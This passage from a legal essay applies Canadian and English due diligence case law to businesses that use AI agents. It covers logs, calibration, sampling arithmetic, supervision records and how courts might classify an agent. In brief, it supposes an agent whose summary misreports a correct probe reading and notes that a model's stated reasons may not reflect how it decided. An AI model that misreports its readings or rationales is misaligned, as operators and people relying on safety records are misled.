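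The trial judge acquitted Imperial Oil, but an appeal judge convicted it and a majority of the Court of Appeal agreed. The majority held that the company should have known MMT was toxic, given its size, its access to experts, its existing knowledge of the additive, the sensitivity of the local waters and the "simplicity of testing". Nobody had identified MMT as toxic, so it was not a priority in the risk programme. According to OHS Insider's *Simply Having an Environmental System Isn't Enough*, management had dismissed the risk because the refinery's separator could handle MMT. The fluid turned out to be a mixture the separator could not handle.

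An agent can fail in the same way. The caterer's agent may read twelve probes every five minutes and log each value correctly, but if the kitchen never cooked the chicken through, storing it at 3°C will not make it safe. Thousands of temperature readings would be evidence about only one hazard. The operator also needs a dated hazard analysis that explains why it chose those checks and how it deals with the dangers the agent cannot detect.

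The measuring instrument must also be accurate. In *R. v. Gould*, which Ronda Vanderhoek describes in a chapter of Ingelson's *Environment in the Courtroom*, an experienced lobster fisher had measured his catch with a gauge that nobody had certified by comparing it with the fisheries department's own. The court convicted him of possessing undersized lobsters. A check record should therefore identify the individual probe and link to its last calibration.

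An accurate reading does not help an operator if it is compared with the wrong limit. In *R. v. Gibson Energy* (Alberta, 2019), chlorinated water leaked from a fire-suppression system into a creek, and a government enforcement officer gave the company far too high a figure for the level at which chlorine becomes harmful. The company was charged with not dealing with the spill properly and pleaded mistake of fact. It lost because it already knew, or should have known, enough about chlorinated water and had made no reasonable inquiries of its own. An agent might take a limit from an old manual, or its model might produce a wrong one, so the record should show where each limit came from and who confirmed it.

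The outcome of *R. v. Brookfield Gardens*, from Prince Edward Island, depended on the quality of the inspection. The company sprayed its crops with pesticide a few days before heavy rain, and run-off reached a river and killed fish. The company had checked the forecast, measured the distance to the river and planted grass as a buffer. After spraying, somebody drove round the field twice without getting out of the truck. The trial judge thought these precautions were enough and acquitted the company. In 2017 an appeal judge called the evidence "scant to say the least" and reversed the acquittal. The judge relied on an expert's view that the field lacked conservation measures and on the better precautions the company took in its other fields. A higher court upheld that decision in 2018.

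A check record has to state how the inspection was done, because "Field inspected" would have been a true entry for the drive round the field but nearly useless as proof. The comparison with the other fields should worry a business that runs the same agent at many sites. If the agent checks the cold store every five minutes in Leeds and every two hours in Hull, the Leeds log is evidence that the business could have checked the Hull store more often.

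### Systems that existed mainly on paper

Waste from oil-sands mining contains bitumen, a tar that floats in mats on settling ponds and traps birds that land on it. In April 2008, about 1,600 waterfowl died on a Syncrude pond in Alberta. The company had a system of sound cannons and scarecrows to scare birds away, but in *R. v. Syncrude Canada Ltd*, Judge Tjosvold (2010) convicted it because it had neither set up a proper system nor taken reasonable steps to make one work.

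Syncrude had written procedures for deterring birds. One called for the deterrents to be active from 1 April, depending on the weather and the arrival of birds, and another for cannons no more than 240 metres apart. But the team leader said there was no formal schedule, and the company did not own enough cannons for that spacing. It had reported 150 cannons and a team of 14 at its older site for the 2001 season, but only 67 cannons and a team of eight across two sites by 2007. The team's start date in 2008 was 14 April, while two competitors had begun putting out cannons on 3 and 8 April. Several team members came later, and the team had one truck when it usually had up to four. Then a storm left 37 centimetres of snow.

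The judge had to decide whether there were any cannons on the pond before the birds landed. Some employees remembered placing a few there on 16 or 17 April, but their accounts contradicted each other. The judge found them honest but mistaken, since they were trying to remember an ordinary working day. He preferred the sworn evidence of a government biologist who went to the pond on 28 April. The team leader's statement supported the biologist's evidence, and a map of the cannons' positions on 24 April was consistent with it.

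A complete agent log would have settled that question quickly, but against Syncrude. In a company email of 17 April that was already awkward for Syncrude, a supervisor mentioned complaints about birds landing and said that most of the cannons would go out the following Tuesday or Wednesday.

Syncrude also relied on its past success, since its reports showed about one dead waterfowl a month in the springs from 2000 to 2007, even after the cuts. The judge gave this little weight because the company had no methodical way of counting. A small team working four days a week could not have found every bird on a pond that size, and some would have landed in the dark. An operator that points to a year without incidents must likewise show that the agent, or somebody else, would have detected any that happened.

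The University of British Columbia lost because it had never introduced its storm drain policy at its ice arena, where the chief engineer had no training on the subject. The engineer allowed a contractor to empty an ammonia solution into a storm drain outside the arena, and investigators found about 70 dead fish in the creek below. A business with good instructions for its agents should be able to show which version each site was running on the day of an incident.

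In *R. v. Mossman and Meckert*, a gold mine in British Columbia discharged water with too much zinc and suspended solids while it was getting no test results, because it had not paid its laboratory. Keen and colleagues write that the laboratory stopped testing, but according to Blakes' *The Buck Stops at the Top*, it withheld the results. The court accepted that Benjamin Mossman, the mine's president and manager, did not know about the unpaid bill or that routine testing had ended, but it convicted him in 2023. It considered the interruption foreseeable and held that he had a duty to make sure the mine stopped operating until it could verify its discharges.

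Mossman appealed twice, and the convictions stood both times. McCarthy Tétrault's *Officer and Director Liability for Environmental Offences Confirmed on Appeal* (2026) reports that the British Columbia Court of Appeal unanimously dismissed the second appeal. The prosecution did not have to prove that Mossman knew about the circumstances of the company's offence. He could have defended himself by proving due diligence, but the firm's *Officer and Director Liability for Environmental Offences may not Require Proof* notes that neither he nor the company presented any evidence of it.

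*Mossman* applies directly to agents. An agent that adjusts a treatment plant whenever a laboratory result is too high will do nothing and log no alarm when no result arrives. The operator has to treat a missing result as a failed check by setting a deadline for each result, deciding in advance when the plant must stop without one, and sending the warning by a route that still works if the agent fails.

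### Choices that nobody documented

Rio Tinto Alcan runs a hydroelectric station on the Kemano River in British Columbia. In April 2011 the provincial power company needed urgent repairs to a connector to avoid the risk of widespread blackouts, and Rio Tinto had to cut the station's output during the work. The river fell 40 centimetres in half an hour, stranding young salmon. Rio Tinto had timed the reduction for high tide to protect the eggs of the eulachon, an endangered fish. It had also consulted the federal fisheries department, which told it to "do what you have to do".

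The trial judge convicted the company because it had done nothing comparable for the salmon. He thought it could have given more consideration to working at night or stationing people along the river to rescue fish. There was evidence that night work would have made the security and equipment problems worse, and that a rescue team took weeks to arrange. On Keen and colleagues' reading, the defence failed because Rio Tinto had no contemporaneous documents to prove that these options were impossible, although it had evidence that it had considered and rejected them. The appeal court upheld the convictions but not a fine of $125,000.

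That reading is open to some doubt, because the judge also criticized the company's conduct, saying it had made no effort to accommodate the salmon. Better records would not have fixed that. The lack of documents made things worse because the company could not convincingly show that it had weighed the salmon against the other risks.

An agent can easily make this kind of record when it has to choose between two harms, by logging the options, the data it had on each, and its stated reason for the choice. The data and the list of options are more dependable evidence than the stated reason, because a model can generate a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached the decision. A manager should make, or at least approve, a choice between protecting one species and another, since the defence depends on the care taken by the people who direct the company.

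### Defences that succeeded

Courts do acquit, as in *R. v. MacMillan Bloedel* (2002), where fuel leaked from underground pipes at the company's site in British Columbia and reached water used by fish. The company had believed the pipes were sound, but microbes had damaged them in a way that differed from ordinary corrosion and that nobody could have foreseen. The Court of Appeal upheld a defence of mistake of fact. The test was whether the company could have foreseen the leak it was charged with, rather than pollution in general.

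The ship *Marathassa* leaked fuel oil into English Bay, off Vancouver, because of two faults left by its builder: badly installed alarm sensors and debris in a valve. In 2019 the court acquitted the ship on both branches of the defence. The crew had tested the alarms regularly, and they could not have found the debris without dismantling the valve. The ship had come from a respected yard under external audit, and its owners had a thorough pollution-prevention plan and had trained the crew in it. The regular tests were convincing because they were part of a larger body of evidence and no reasonable test would have found the fault.

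In 2011 an Ontario court acquitted the City of Thunder Bay after low water below its dam stranded and killed smelt, a small fish. The City had no report of a similar event since the dam opened in 1984. Before the incident, it had noticed the dry spring and asked the provincial ministry what minimum flow was needed. That probably explains why past success helped Thunder Bay's defence but not that of Syncrude, which had cut its staff and equipment without any expert analysis. An operator that replaces the model inside its agent has also changed its system, and should be slow to rely on the old model's record without new tests.

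In *R. v. Harris*, a fishing case Vanderhoek cites, the crew broke the rules by departing from the captain's instructions. They had followed those instructions for well over a year, and the court accepted that he could reasonably expect them to continue. A long log of an agent following its instructions might support a similar argument if conditions on the day of a violation resembled those in the log.

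The workplace-safety case against the City of Greater Sudbury also ended in an acquittal. The Supreme Court of Canada left the City's due diligence undecided in 2023, and the Ontario Superior Court upheld the defence in August 2024. The evidence showed that the City had little control over the site, had assessed the contractor's ability before hiring it, and had monitored the work. That was enough even though the fence and the signaller were both missing when a grader struck a pedestrian. In workplace cases, Canadian courts generally ask whether a reasonable person would have seen that the circumstances created a hazard that called for action, not whether the accident itself was foreseeable.

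In Canada, a defendant can prove due diligence without explaining exactly what went wrong. After a pipe failure at Petro-Canada caused a petrol spill, the trial judge refused to apply the defence, but the Ontario Court of Appeal held in 2003 that the company need not prove the precise cause, according to Mondaq's *Courts Give Further Direction on Due Diligence*. This matters for AI agents because engineers often cannot say why a model produced a particular output. A Canadian operator could still prove that it had good systems to prevent, detect and limit failures, whereas the American upset defence requires the company to identify the cause. Knowing the cause still helps in Canada, because the defendant can then point to the specific steps it took against that kind of failure.

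Good conduct after an offence does not prove that the defendant took reasonable precautions against it. In *R. v. Boyd*, a crab fisher carelessly set traps close to a closed area, and they drifted into it. He contacted the fisheries department the next day, and the trial judge acquitted him partly because he had been forthright. The appeal court overturned the acquittal because only care taken to prevent the offence was relevant. An agent's prompt report of a spill may reduce the fine, or be a defence to a separate charge of failing to report, but it does not prove that the operator took care to prevent the spill.

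### Whether hindsight is eroding the defence

Keen and colleagues argue that Canadian courts increasingly judge precautions with hindsight. Once something has gone wrong, a judge can nearly always think of a further measure that would have prevented it. If the judge treats the absence of that measure as a lack of care, the offence becomes one of absolute liability in practice. Keen and colleagues also fear that businesses may find it safer not to look for risks than to identify and document them, because the defence of mistake of fact seems less exposed to hindsight.

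The authors have an interest in the matter. Matthew Keen and Michael Manhas are partners in the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, and Yasser Bouhid is legal counsel at Rio Tinto Alcan, the defendant in one of the cases the article criticises. They wrote it for a seminar of the Canadian Energy Law Foundation. Their interest does not make the argument wrong, but they chose the cases, and they do not count how often the defence succeeded in earlier and later years, though evidence of that sort is needed to show a trend.

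*Imperial Oil* is their best example. Justice Newbury dissented on appeal, saying the majority was applying "a standard of perfection". *Brookfield Gardens* also gives them some support. Two judges looked at the same precautions, and the one who acquitted had tried harder to see them as they appeared before the rain.

*Mossman* is much weaker support. The defendant offered no evidence of due diligence and would have lost under any standard, so the case cannot show that the standard has risen, even though the trial judge's reference to the lack of a "fool proof system" sounds like a demand for perfection.

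In *Syncrude*, by contrast, Judge Tjosvold said that the defence does not require clairvoyance, perfection or superhuman effort. He declined to require the bird-deterrent system that an expert witness had described as the reasonable minimum. He also thought that the birds would probably have died even with deterrents in place, so he could hardly have reasoned backwards from the deaths to a measure that would have prevented them. He convicted the company because it had prepared late and badly for a known risk, and two competitors had shown that an earlier start was possible.

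Vanderhoek, who writes from experience of federal prosecutions, sees a different problem. She says trial judges repeatedly forget who has to prove what, and acquit defendants who have offered little or no evidence of care. In *R. v. Arbuckle*, one of her examples, the regulations allowed a catch to include a limited share of undersized herring, measured from at least four samples of at least 50 fish each. The defendants offered no evidence that they had done this and only attacked the inspectors' sampling. They won at trial and lost on appeal. If most reversed acquittals are like that one, appeal courts are enforcing the ordinary burden of proof when they reverse. Her examples are selective too, and come mainly from fisheries in Atlantic Canada.

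Rick Libman, an Ontario judge, argues in *Is Presuming Guilt for Regulatory Offences still Constitutional but Wrong* that making defendants prove they took care is hard to justify when they could go to prison. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld this reversed burden by five votes to four in 1991. Libman would require the prosecution to prove a guilty mind whenever it seeks a prison sentence. That change would do little for a company facing a fine, but it could matter a great deal to the manager who supervises the company's AI agents.

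On this evidence, hindsight is a danger in individual cases, particularly where the missing precaution was simple, but nobody has shown a general decline. The best protection is a dated record of what the business knew and considered before the event, and the date matters almost as much as the contents. Keen and colleagues recommend written risk assessments that state how likely and how serious each harm is, the alternatives, and the reasons for the decision. For an agent, that would include the failures the operator expected, the tests it ran for them, and the safeguards it rejected as too costly or ineffective.

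A business that uses an agent will also find it harder to benefit from not checking for hazards, because the log preserves every reading and warning that reached the system, including those no person opened. If the agent repeatedly logged a hazard, the business's claim that nobody could have known about it will sound weak.

### How much checking is enough in England

The English cases on checking involve shops and importers, and several predate the current food legislation. They are still useful because the statutes involved used the same test of all reasonable precautions and all due diligence.

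In *Garrett v Boots Chemists* (1980), Boots had sold pencils containing more lead and chromium than safety regulations allowed. It had told its suppliers about the regulations and made compliance a condition of its orders, but had not tested any pencils itself. The magistrates acquitted Boots, but the High Court disagreed because random sampling was an obvious precaution for a business of that size. The Lord Chief Justice added that what was reasonable for a large retailer might not be reasonable for a village shop.

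*Rotherham v Raysun* (1988) concerned children's wax crayons from Hong Kong, some of which contained too much toxic material. The importer had arranged for tests in Hong Kong, expected to hear only about bad results, and heard nothing. In England it tested one packet from a consignment of 10,800 dozen, and the High Court held that this fell short of due diligence. The silence from Hong Kong did not help the importer, since it could equally have meant good results or no tests at all. Likewise, if an agent reports only exceptions, its operator cannot use the absence of reports to prove that checks were run.

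Some arithmetic shows how little the one packet proved. If a fraction *p* of the packets is defective and the importer tests *n* packets chosen at random from a large consignment, the chance of finding at least one defective packet is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one packet in a hundred was defective, a single test would have had a 1% chance of finding the problem. To have a 95% chance, the importer would have needed to test 299 packets, about 0.2% of the 129,600 in the consignment. The number of tests needed would be almost the same for a consignment ten times as large. An operator should therefore record how many items the agent checked, how it selected them and what rate of defects the sample could detect, which together are much more informative than the percentage of stock checked.

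In *Croydon v Pinch a Pound* (2010), a discount shop had sold a knife to somebody under 18. The High Court emphasised the word "all", so a shop that has taken several sensible precautions does not establish the defence if it failed to take another reasonable one. This resembles the Canadian concern with alternatives and is open to the same complaint about hindsight. But the precaution must be reasonable, so it is not enough for a prosecutor to suggest something the shop could conceivably have done.

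Birmingham City Council charged Tesco with 22 offences after inspectors found food past its use-by date in three of the company's shops. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Selling food after its use by date*, Tesco accepted that the food would not have been on sale if staff had followed its procedures. Tesco argued that the food was not unsafe and that it had exercised due diligence. The High Court of Justice's *Tesco Stores Limited v Birmingham Magistrates' Court* (2020) dealt only with the first argument. Tesco lost, so the case could go to trial.

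The due diligence defence never produced a ruling useful to other businesses. Tesco pleaded guilty, and the magistrates' court fined it more than £7.5 million in April 2021, Local Government Lawyer reports. *Court fines Tesco £7.5 million for selling out of date food* (East and Weston, 2021) reports that some of the food was 17 days past its date. If staff were supposed to check the shelves every day, they had missed that item about 17 times. Someone can miss an item once even in a good system, but a run of misses like that suggests that nobody was checking whether the checks took place, and a supervisor could have seen it in the records within days.

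### When checking costs almost nothing

Cost is one of the *Commander* factors, and it explains why the English court expected more of Boots than of a village shop. The majority in *Imperial Oil* counted the simplicity of testing against the company. In *Syncrude*, the judge noted that he had heard no evidence that the alternatives were unaffordable, and used competitors' practice to show what was feasible. None of these cases involved an agent, but their reasoning suggests that cheap automated checks will raise the standard of care. If an agent can make a check for a fraction of a penny, its operator has little basis for arguing that the check was too expensive. As more caterers monitor their cold stores continuously, a caterer that reads the thermometer twice a day will find it harder to say that it did everything reasonable.

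The effect should be greatest for a business that already has the equipment. Suppose the caterer's agent can read every probe every five minutes but is set to read them once a night. Changing the setting would cost nothing, and after *Pinch a Pound* a prosecutor would ask why nobody changed it. The caterer may have a good reason not to take readings every five minutes. Food warms slowly, so readings every half hour might detect any dangerous rise in time. The caterer should have recorded its reason when it chose the interval.

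The standard can rise only so far, because an agent makes only some checks cheap. It can read an air-temperature probe at almost no cost, but testing a crayon for lead still requires a laboratory and destroys the crayon. Nor can an agent get a use-by date from the ordinary barcode on a packet, which identifies only the product. The shop would need cameras, newer codes or a person to enter the dates.

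A large number of readings can also be weaker evidence than it seems. The formula for the crayons assumes random, independent selection, but readings from one probe can share an error. If the probe reads two degrees too low, all 120 of its readings in a ten-hour night will be wrong by the same amount. One reading from a second, calibrated thermometer would be better evidence than another thousand from the first. Where a court expects more checking, an operator will often do better to add a different kind of check than to repeat the same one more often.

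Staff also have to respond to the alarms. If the agent raises forty a night and thirty-nine are false, someone still has to deal with them all, and staff who see too many false alarms begin to ignore them. A business could reasonably choose a less sensitive setting for that reason, but it would need the alarm figures to justify the choice. More checks also mean more recorded problems, and ignoring an alarm is worse for the defence than omitting a check that the law did not require.

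A business may be tempted to remove the people who used to do its checks once an agent can do them cheaply. Syncrude let its bird team shrink as members retired, because managers thought the remaining staff were coping. The judge found no scientific or expert basis for the cuts. A caterer that ends its night inspections once the agent is running needs better grounds than Syncrude had. It could run both for several weeks, compare what each found, and keep the results. The night inspector may have been noticing problems that probes do not measure, such as a door that does not close properly or a tray on the wrong shelf.

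## Relying on someone or something else: how courts might treat an AI agent

An AI agent is not a legal person, so no court can convict it and no business can employ it in the legal sense. But courts have long judged businesses that relied on a shop manager, a specialist firm or a machine, and they will probably reason from those cases. A court could treat an agent's mistake as the operator's own act, an employee's lapse, a contractor's fault or a defect in equipment. Which one it chooses affects whom the operator can blame and what evidence of care the operator needs.

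An AI agent's legal status matters less under some statutes. The main defence in the *Food Safety Act 1990* depends on the accused's precautions and diligence, so an English caterer relying on it would not have to define its agent's legal status. That status becomes important when the caterer blames somebody else, because it must then identify a person.

### The operator's own act

The simplest view is that an agent is a tool and its actions are the operator's. If the agent releases unsafe chicken to the vans, the caterer has placed that chicken on the market, just as if a conveyor belt had carried the trays out.

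*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), takes a similar view of civil law. IMDA convened more than twenty members of the country's legal community to discuss the subject. According to the paper, people and companies are accountable for their actions whether or not they use AI to carry them out, and nobody can meaningfully hold an AI agent itself accountable. The paper expressly excludes criminal law, so it supports the same view in criminal cases only by analogy.

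A court would almost certainly attribute the prohibited act to the operator, but it is less clear that it would also attribute the agent's carelessness. If it did, the due diligence defence would fail whenever the agent made a careless mistake, however well the operator had chosen and supervised it. The best authority against that result is the House of Lords' decision in *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971).

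In September 1969, a poster in the window of a Tesco shop in Northwich, England, offered washing powder at a shilling off. The specially marked packs ran out, and an assistant filled the shelf with ordinary packs at the full price. She did not tell the manager, Mr Clement, and he did not check the shelf. A pensioner had to pay the full price and complained. Prosecutors charged Tesco under the Trade Descriptions Act 1968. To escape conviction, Tesco had to prove that it had been diligent and that the offence was due to a cause such as the act or default of "another person".

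The House of Lords acquitted Tesco. It held that Clement was another person and that his carelessness was not the company's, because the directors had kept control through a chain of supervisors. But Lord Reid said that a delegate's acts count as the company's own if the board gives the delegate "full discretion to act independently of instructions from them".

A prosecutor might use that exception against an operator that let an agent run a plant without limits. But Reid was explaining how a company acts through living people, and Lord Diplock looked for the "natural persons" to whom the company had entrusted its powers. An agent fits neither description. The prosecutor would do better to argue that the managers themselves were careless to give the agent so much freedom.

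### An employee's lapse

An AI agent does work that employees used to do. Like them, it follows instructions, has some discretion and sometimes makes mistakes despite good preparation. If a business can escape conviction when a well-trained manager fails to check a shelf, it seems fair to protect a business in the same way when its well-tested agent fails to check a fridge.

Tesco had strong evidence that it had prepared and supervised Clement. The magistrates found that it had selected him carefully, sent him on a six-day management course and given him a further half-day of training on the 1968 Act. An inspector who covered only six to eight shops visited the shop every week, and an area controller and a regional director supervised the inspector.

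The check records were much worse. Clement had written "All special offers O.K." that morning without looking at the washing powder, and after the complaint he filled in the entries for earlier days that week. Tesco could still prove its defence because its evidence of selection, training and supervision did not depend on Clement's book. An operator whose only evidence of supervision is the agent's own reports would have no such protection. Reid also warned magistrates not to accept "a paper scheme and perfunctory efforts to enforce it".

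Diplock equated due diligence with the absence of negligence, and called negligence a reprehensible state of mind. The question put to the High Court in *London Borough of Croydon v Pinch A Pound (UK) Ltd* drew on that passage. The court stressed that a business must take *all* reasonable precautions, so avoiding obvious carelessness may not be enough for an operator.

The comparison between an AI agent and an employee is weakest on who can be convicted of the offence. The prosecution in *Tesco* complained that large companies would escape liability where small shopkeepers would not. Reid replied that Clement was the shopkeeper's equivalent and was himself liable to prosecution. Section 20 of the Food Safety Act 1990 likewise makes the person whose default caused an offence guilty of it. If an AI agent caused the offence and the operator was acquitted, there might be nobody to convict.

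Mr Fletcher-Cooke objected in the House of Commons that nobody had expected a large company to escape liability "simply by blaming one of its managers" (Hansard, 1971). Lord Drumalbyn, speaking for the government, told the House of Lords that Parliament had accepted that possibility when it debated the law (Hansard, 1971). The objection would be stronger if the company blamed software rather than a manager.

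Diplock said in his speech that a business that cannot identify the person at fault reveals a defect in how it allocates duties. This suggests that an operator should be able to name the people who set the agent's limits, approved its latest version and were responsible for reading its warnings. One of them may be the person whose default caused the offence.

British workplace law appears stricter. Under regulation 21 of the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999, an employer has no defence based on the act or default of an employee, or of a competent person it appointed to help with safety. But in *R v Nelson Group Services* (1998), the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of a gas maintenance company whose fitters had left appliances dangerous. A fitter's carelessness did not by itself prevent the company from showing that it had done everything reasonably practicable,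 including training and supervising its staff.

The Court of Appeal reconciled regulation 21 with that approach in *R v HTM* (2006). It held that reasonable practicability is part of the employer's duty, so the regulation does not stop an employer from giving evidence of its own precautions. An operator could similarly argue that it did all that was reasonably practicable to prevent its agent's mistake, but simply showing that the agent made the mistake would not be a defence.

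In the United States, an employer can answer a citation from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which normally carries a civil penalty, by proving unpreventable employee misconduct. The defence has four elements, and each has a rough equivalent for an agent:

- **Rules.** The employer had work rules designed to prevent the violation. An agent's rules are its instructions and the limits built into the software around it.
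- **Communication.** The employer communicated the rules adequately. An operator would need the exact instructions the model received that day, since a rule in a manual that never reached the model could not have guided it.
- **Detection.** The employer took steps to discover violations. An operator could compare a sample of the agent's decisions with independent measurements.
- **Enforcement.** The employer enforced the rules effectively when it found violations. Nobody can discipline software, but an operator can correct it, test it again or take the task away from it.

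The *Nelson* reasoning and the American defence both work best for an isolated lapse in a sound system. An agent's mistake may not be isolated, because every copy of the model can share the same weakness. An operator that claims a failure is rare needs figures to prove it, which a short trial will not provide.

By the same arithmetic as for the wax crayons, an agent with a 1% error rate would have about a 5% chance of interpreting 300 test readings without a mistake. At 1,440 readings a night, it would average about 14 mistakes a night. To rule out an average of one mistake a night with 95% confidence, the operator would need the agent to interpret about 4,300 test readings without a mistake. This assumes the test readings are independent and resemble those on real nights.

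### A contractor's fault

An operator that rents an agent from a specialist supplier may know little about how the agent works. The supplier chooses the model, updates it and may run it on its own servers. The operator can argue that it acted as a sensible business would by hiring an expert for work beyond its own competence.

The University of British Columbia argued that it had relied on an expert contractor, CIMCO Refrigeration, which emptied ammonia into a storm drain at the ice arena. CIMCO was qualified to handle ammonia, but it pleaded guilty. As Keen and colleagues recount, the court accepted that hiring an expert was part of the University's system for preventing pollution. It still convicted the University, because the use of the storm drain was within the University's knowledge and control. The chief engineer who allowed the discharge had also barred the contractor from using the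 indoor drain. A recent chlorine leak from the University's pool had killed hundreds of fish, which made the lack of precautions at the arena harder to excuse. The University's appeal failed in 2020.

An operator could easily repeat the University's mistake. Even if the supplier has built a capable agent, the operator decides which valves the agent can open and which drains those valves lead to. The operator's records should show that it told the supplier about the site's hazards and checked the permissions it gave the agent.

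The City of Greater Sudbury's acquittal over the pedestrian's death at its roadworks shows that relying on a contractor can succeed as a defence. Law360 Canada's *Tied SCC rules city liable as ‘employer’ for workplace safety breaches* (2023) explains that the Supreme Court of Canada could split evenly because Justice Brown left after hearing the appeal. Neither group of four judges settled the law for later cases, although the Federal Court cited passages from both when discussing due diligence in 2025.

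Justice Martin's opinion in the Supreme Court of Canada suggested that an owner could show that it had checked the contractor's expertise, capacity to comply and record of past offences. The owner could also show that it had warned the contractor about hazards and monitored the work.

The Ontario Superior Court found evidence of most of this in 2024. The City had used the contractor, Interpaving, on about 40 projects in five years and required Interpaving's workers to take safety training designed for City projects. A City employee testified that the City lacked the expertise to run the work and knew it was paying a premium for a firm that had it. City staff had raised concerns about signs, crossings and fencing. About two weeks before the death, they reported chaos at the intersection, and a senior Interpaving manager dealt with it.

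The City had kept wide powers, including the power to suspend the project, but there was no evidence it had ever used them. The court did not regard the City's inspections as control, and it could overturn the trial judge's 2018 findings only for a clear and important error. McCarthy Tétrault's *A Sigh of Relief for Owner-Employers* (2024) stresses that such decisions depend heavily on their facts. The following March, the Ontario Court of Appeal refused the ministry permission to appeal, and McCarthy Tétrault's *Due Diligence Delivered* describes the 2024 ruling as the final decision in the case.

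An operator will struggle to match the City's position. Interpaving had agreed to control the whole project and take responsibility for legal compliance. A software supplier may promise only that its service will be available, and disclaim responsibility for the results. The operator also writes many of the agent's instructions and can usually switch it off, so it can't easily argue that it lacked control.

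Other Canadian cases show that reliance on another firm's information must be reasonable. In *London Excavators*, a subcontractor failed to prove due diligence because it had unreasonably relied on what the general contractor told it about the location of a hazard. In *R. v. Anachemia Solvents*, a court dismissed charges against a haulier that had carried prohibited waste, because it had reasonably relied on information from a waste recycler that had testing procedures to keep such waste out. An operator that relies on a supplier's assurances should know what tests support them.

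### A defect in equipment

Treating the agent as equipment fits its legal status best, because software is something a business buys, installs and maintains. A business whose equipment failed can still prove due diligence if reasonable inspection would not have revealed the fault.

The *Marathassa*, for example, was acquitted on both branches of the defence. The badly fitted alarm sensors had left small holes in a fuel tank, which let oil leak into a compartment containing pipes. When the crew washed out a cargo hold and pumped the water overboard, the pump also drew in oil through a valve that debris had kept open. The court accepted the defence's argument that it had reasonably believed the ship met international standards and had no such defects.

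The comparison helps an operator most when the fault is in a probe, a cable or the harness, and is less convincing when the model itself makes a mistake. Nobody on the *Marathassa* had reason to suspect debris in that valve, but AI models are widely known to produce false statements sometimes. An operator may be unable to predict a particular error, but it can expect errors and arrange for something else to catch them.

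Few agents come with assurance comparable to the external audits of the ship's builder. A supplier can also change a hosted model remotely, whereas a valve stays the same until someone replaces it. The operator therefore needs a record of each change to the model.

A court will probably treat an agent as part of the operator's own equipment but expect the operator to supervise it more like an employee. Periodic inspection alone would be a weak precaution because an agent, unlike a valve, makes choices.

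### When a false reading makes the operator's belief reasonable

In Canada, an operator can also plead mistake of fact, the branch of the defence based on an honest and reasonable belief. A Canadian caterer could plead this if it relied on its agent's report that a fridge was at 4°C when it was at 12°C. English food law has no such separate defence, so an English caterer would offer the same evidence as part of its due diligence defence.

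If the agent released the food at night while everyone was asleep, it may be hard to say who held the belief. Under Australian federal law, as set out in the Attorney-General's Department's *12.5 Mistake of fact (strict liability)*, a company can rely on this defence only if the employee, agent or officer who carried out the conduct held the mistaken belief. "Agent" here almost certainly means a person acting for the company, not software. The company must also prove due diligence, and even reasonable ignorance is not enough.

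Canadian courts have accepted more general beliefs. MacMillan Bloedel believed that its underground pipes were sound, and the *Marathassa* defence concerned a belief about how the ship was built. A Canadian caterer could therefore say that its manager believed the cold store was working and that the agent would report any problem. The caterer would need evidence of why the manager believed this, such as trial results and the reports the manager had read.

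*MacMillan Bloedel* also shows how close these cases can be. The trial judge thought the company's belief was honest but unreasonable and convicted it, but the appeal courts disagreed and acquitted. According to Mondaq, the resulting test has two steps when the cause is known. A court asks whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the incident and, if so, whether it took all reasonable steps to prevent it.

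Whether the caterer's belief was reasonable depends largely on where the false figure came from:

- **The probe was wrong.** If it returned 4°C despite recent calibration and a sensible position, the caterer has a good argument. Keen and colleagues give the similar example of a reputable laboratory that sends a customer the wrong test results.
- **The probe was right and the agent misreported it.** If the harness logged 12°C and the agent's summary gave 4°C, the caterer already had the correct figure. An automatic comparison would have cost very little, so a court may well find that relying on the summary alone was unreasonable.
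- **The manager misunderstood the risk.** If the agent correctly reported 12°C and the manager thought that was safe, the caterer knew the relevant fact. The defence often fails when the accused knew the facts but did not realise what they implied.

Warning signs can make a previously reasonable belief unreasonable. Gibson Energy could not rely on a government officer's wrong figure for chlorine, partly because it had no plan for a chlorine release and knew that its pipes and valves often failed. If a driver had told the caterer on Monday that trays from the fridge felt warm, the caterer could not reasonably rely on Tuesday's reading of 4°C without checking it.

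### Laws that bar blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused harm autonomously. The law covers civil claims, not prosecutions. It preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. A business sued in California could therefore still present relevant records of testing and supervision.

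A similar rule would change little in a strict-liability prosecution. Proving that the agent acted alone does not show that the operator took reasonable precautions, and it may suggest that nobody was supervising the agent.

IMDA's working group left open who should bear the loss under civil law when every business involved has taken sensible safeguards and the agent still causes harm in a way nobody expected. The group suggested considering who benefits from the agent, how transparent the parties were and how reasonable it was to rely on the agent. A criminal court can decide guilt without allocating the loss. If the operator proves that it took all reasonable care, the court should acquit it, though the victim may still be able to sue.

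The group also warned that cost, time and trade secrets can make it impracticable to find out what an agent did. That usually hurts the injured person in a civil claim, who has to prove the case, but it hurts the operator in a prosecution with a due diligence defence.

### Records of selection, testing, limits, supervision and correction

An operator cannot know which comparison a court will adopt, so it should keep records that would support its defence under any of them. The table lists the most useful evidence for each.

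| Record | Own act | Employee's lapse | Contractor's fault | Defect in equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Why managers gave the task to an agent, and who approved it | How the agent compared with the staff who did the work before | The supplier's expertise, past work and known failures | Specifications, certificates and audits |
| Testing | The results managers saw before approving it | Trials of ordinary and unusual tasks, with error rates | The supplier's tests and the operator's own acceptance tests | Calibration, and tests with a probe or connection disabled |
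| Limits | Decisions that managers reserved for people | The exact instructions in force on the day | Duties the supplier accepted, and hazards the operator disclosed | Safe operating range and automatic cut-offs |
| Supervision | Reports managers read and decisions they made | Spot checks by a named supervisor | Monitoring, meetings and complaints sent to the supplier | Inspections, maintenance and software changes |
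| Correction | What managers changed after a failure | New instructions, repeat tests or removal from the task | Notices to the supplier and proof that its remedy worked | Repair, replacement and recalibration |

One document can often serve as several of these records. A dated trial report, for example, could show that managers made a careful decision, that the agent was competent and that the equipment worked. The supplier will hold some of the other records, including its own test results and the dates of model updates, so the operator should secure access to them in the contract.

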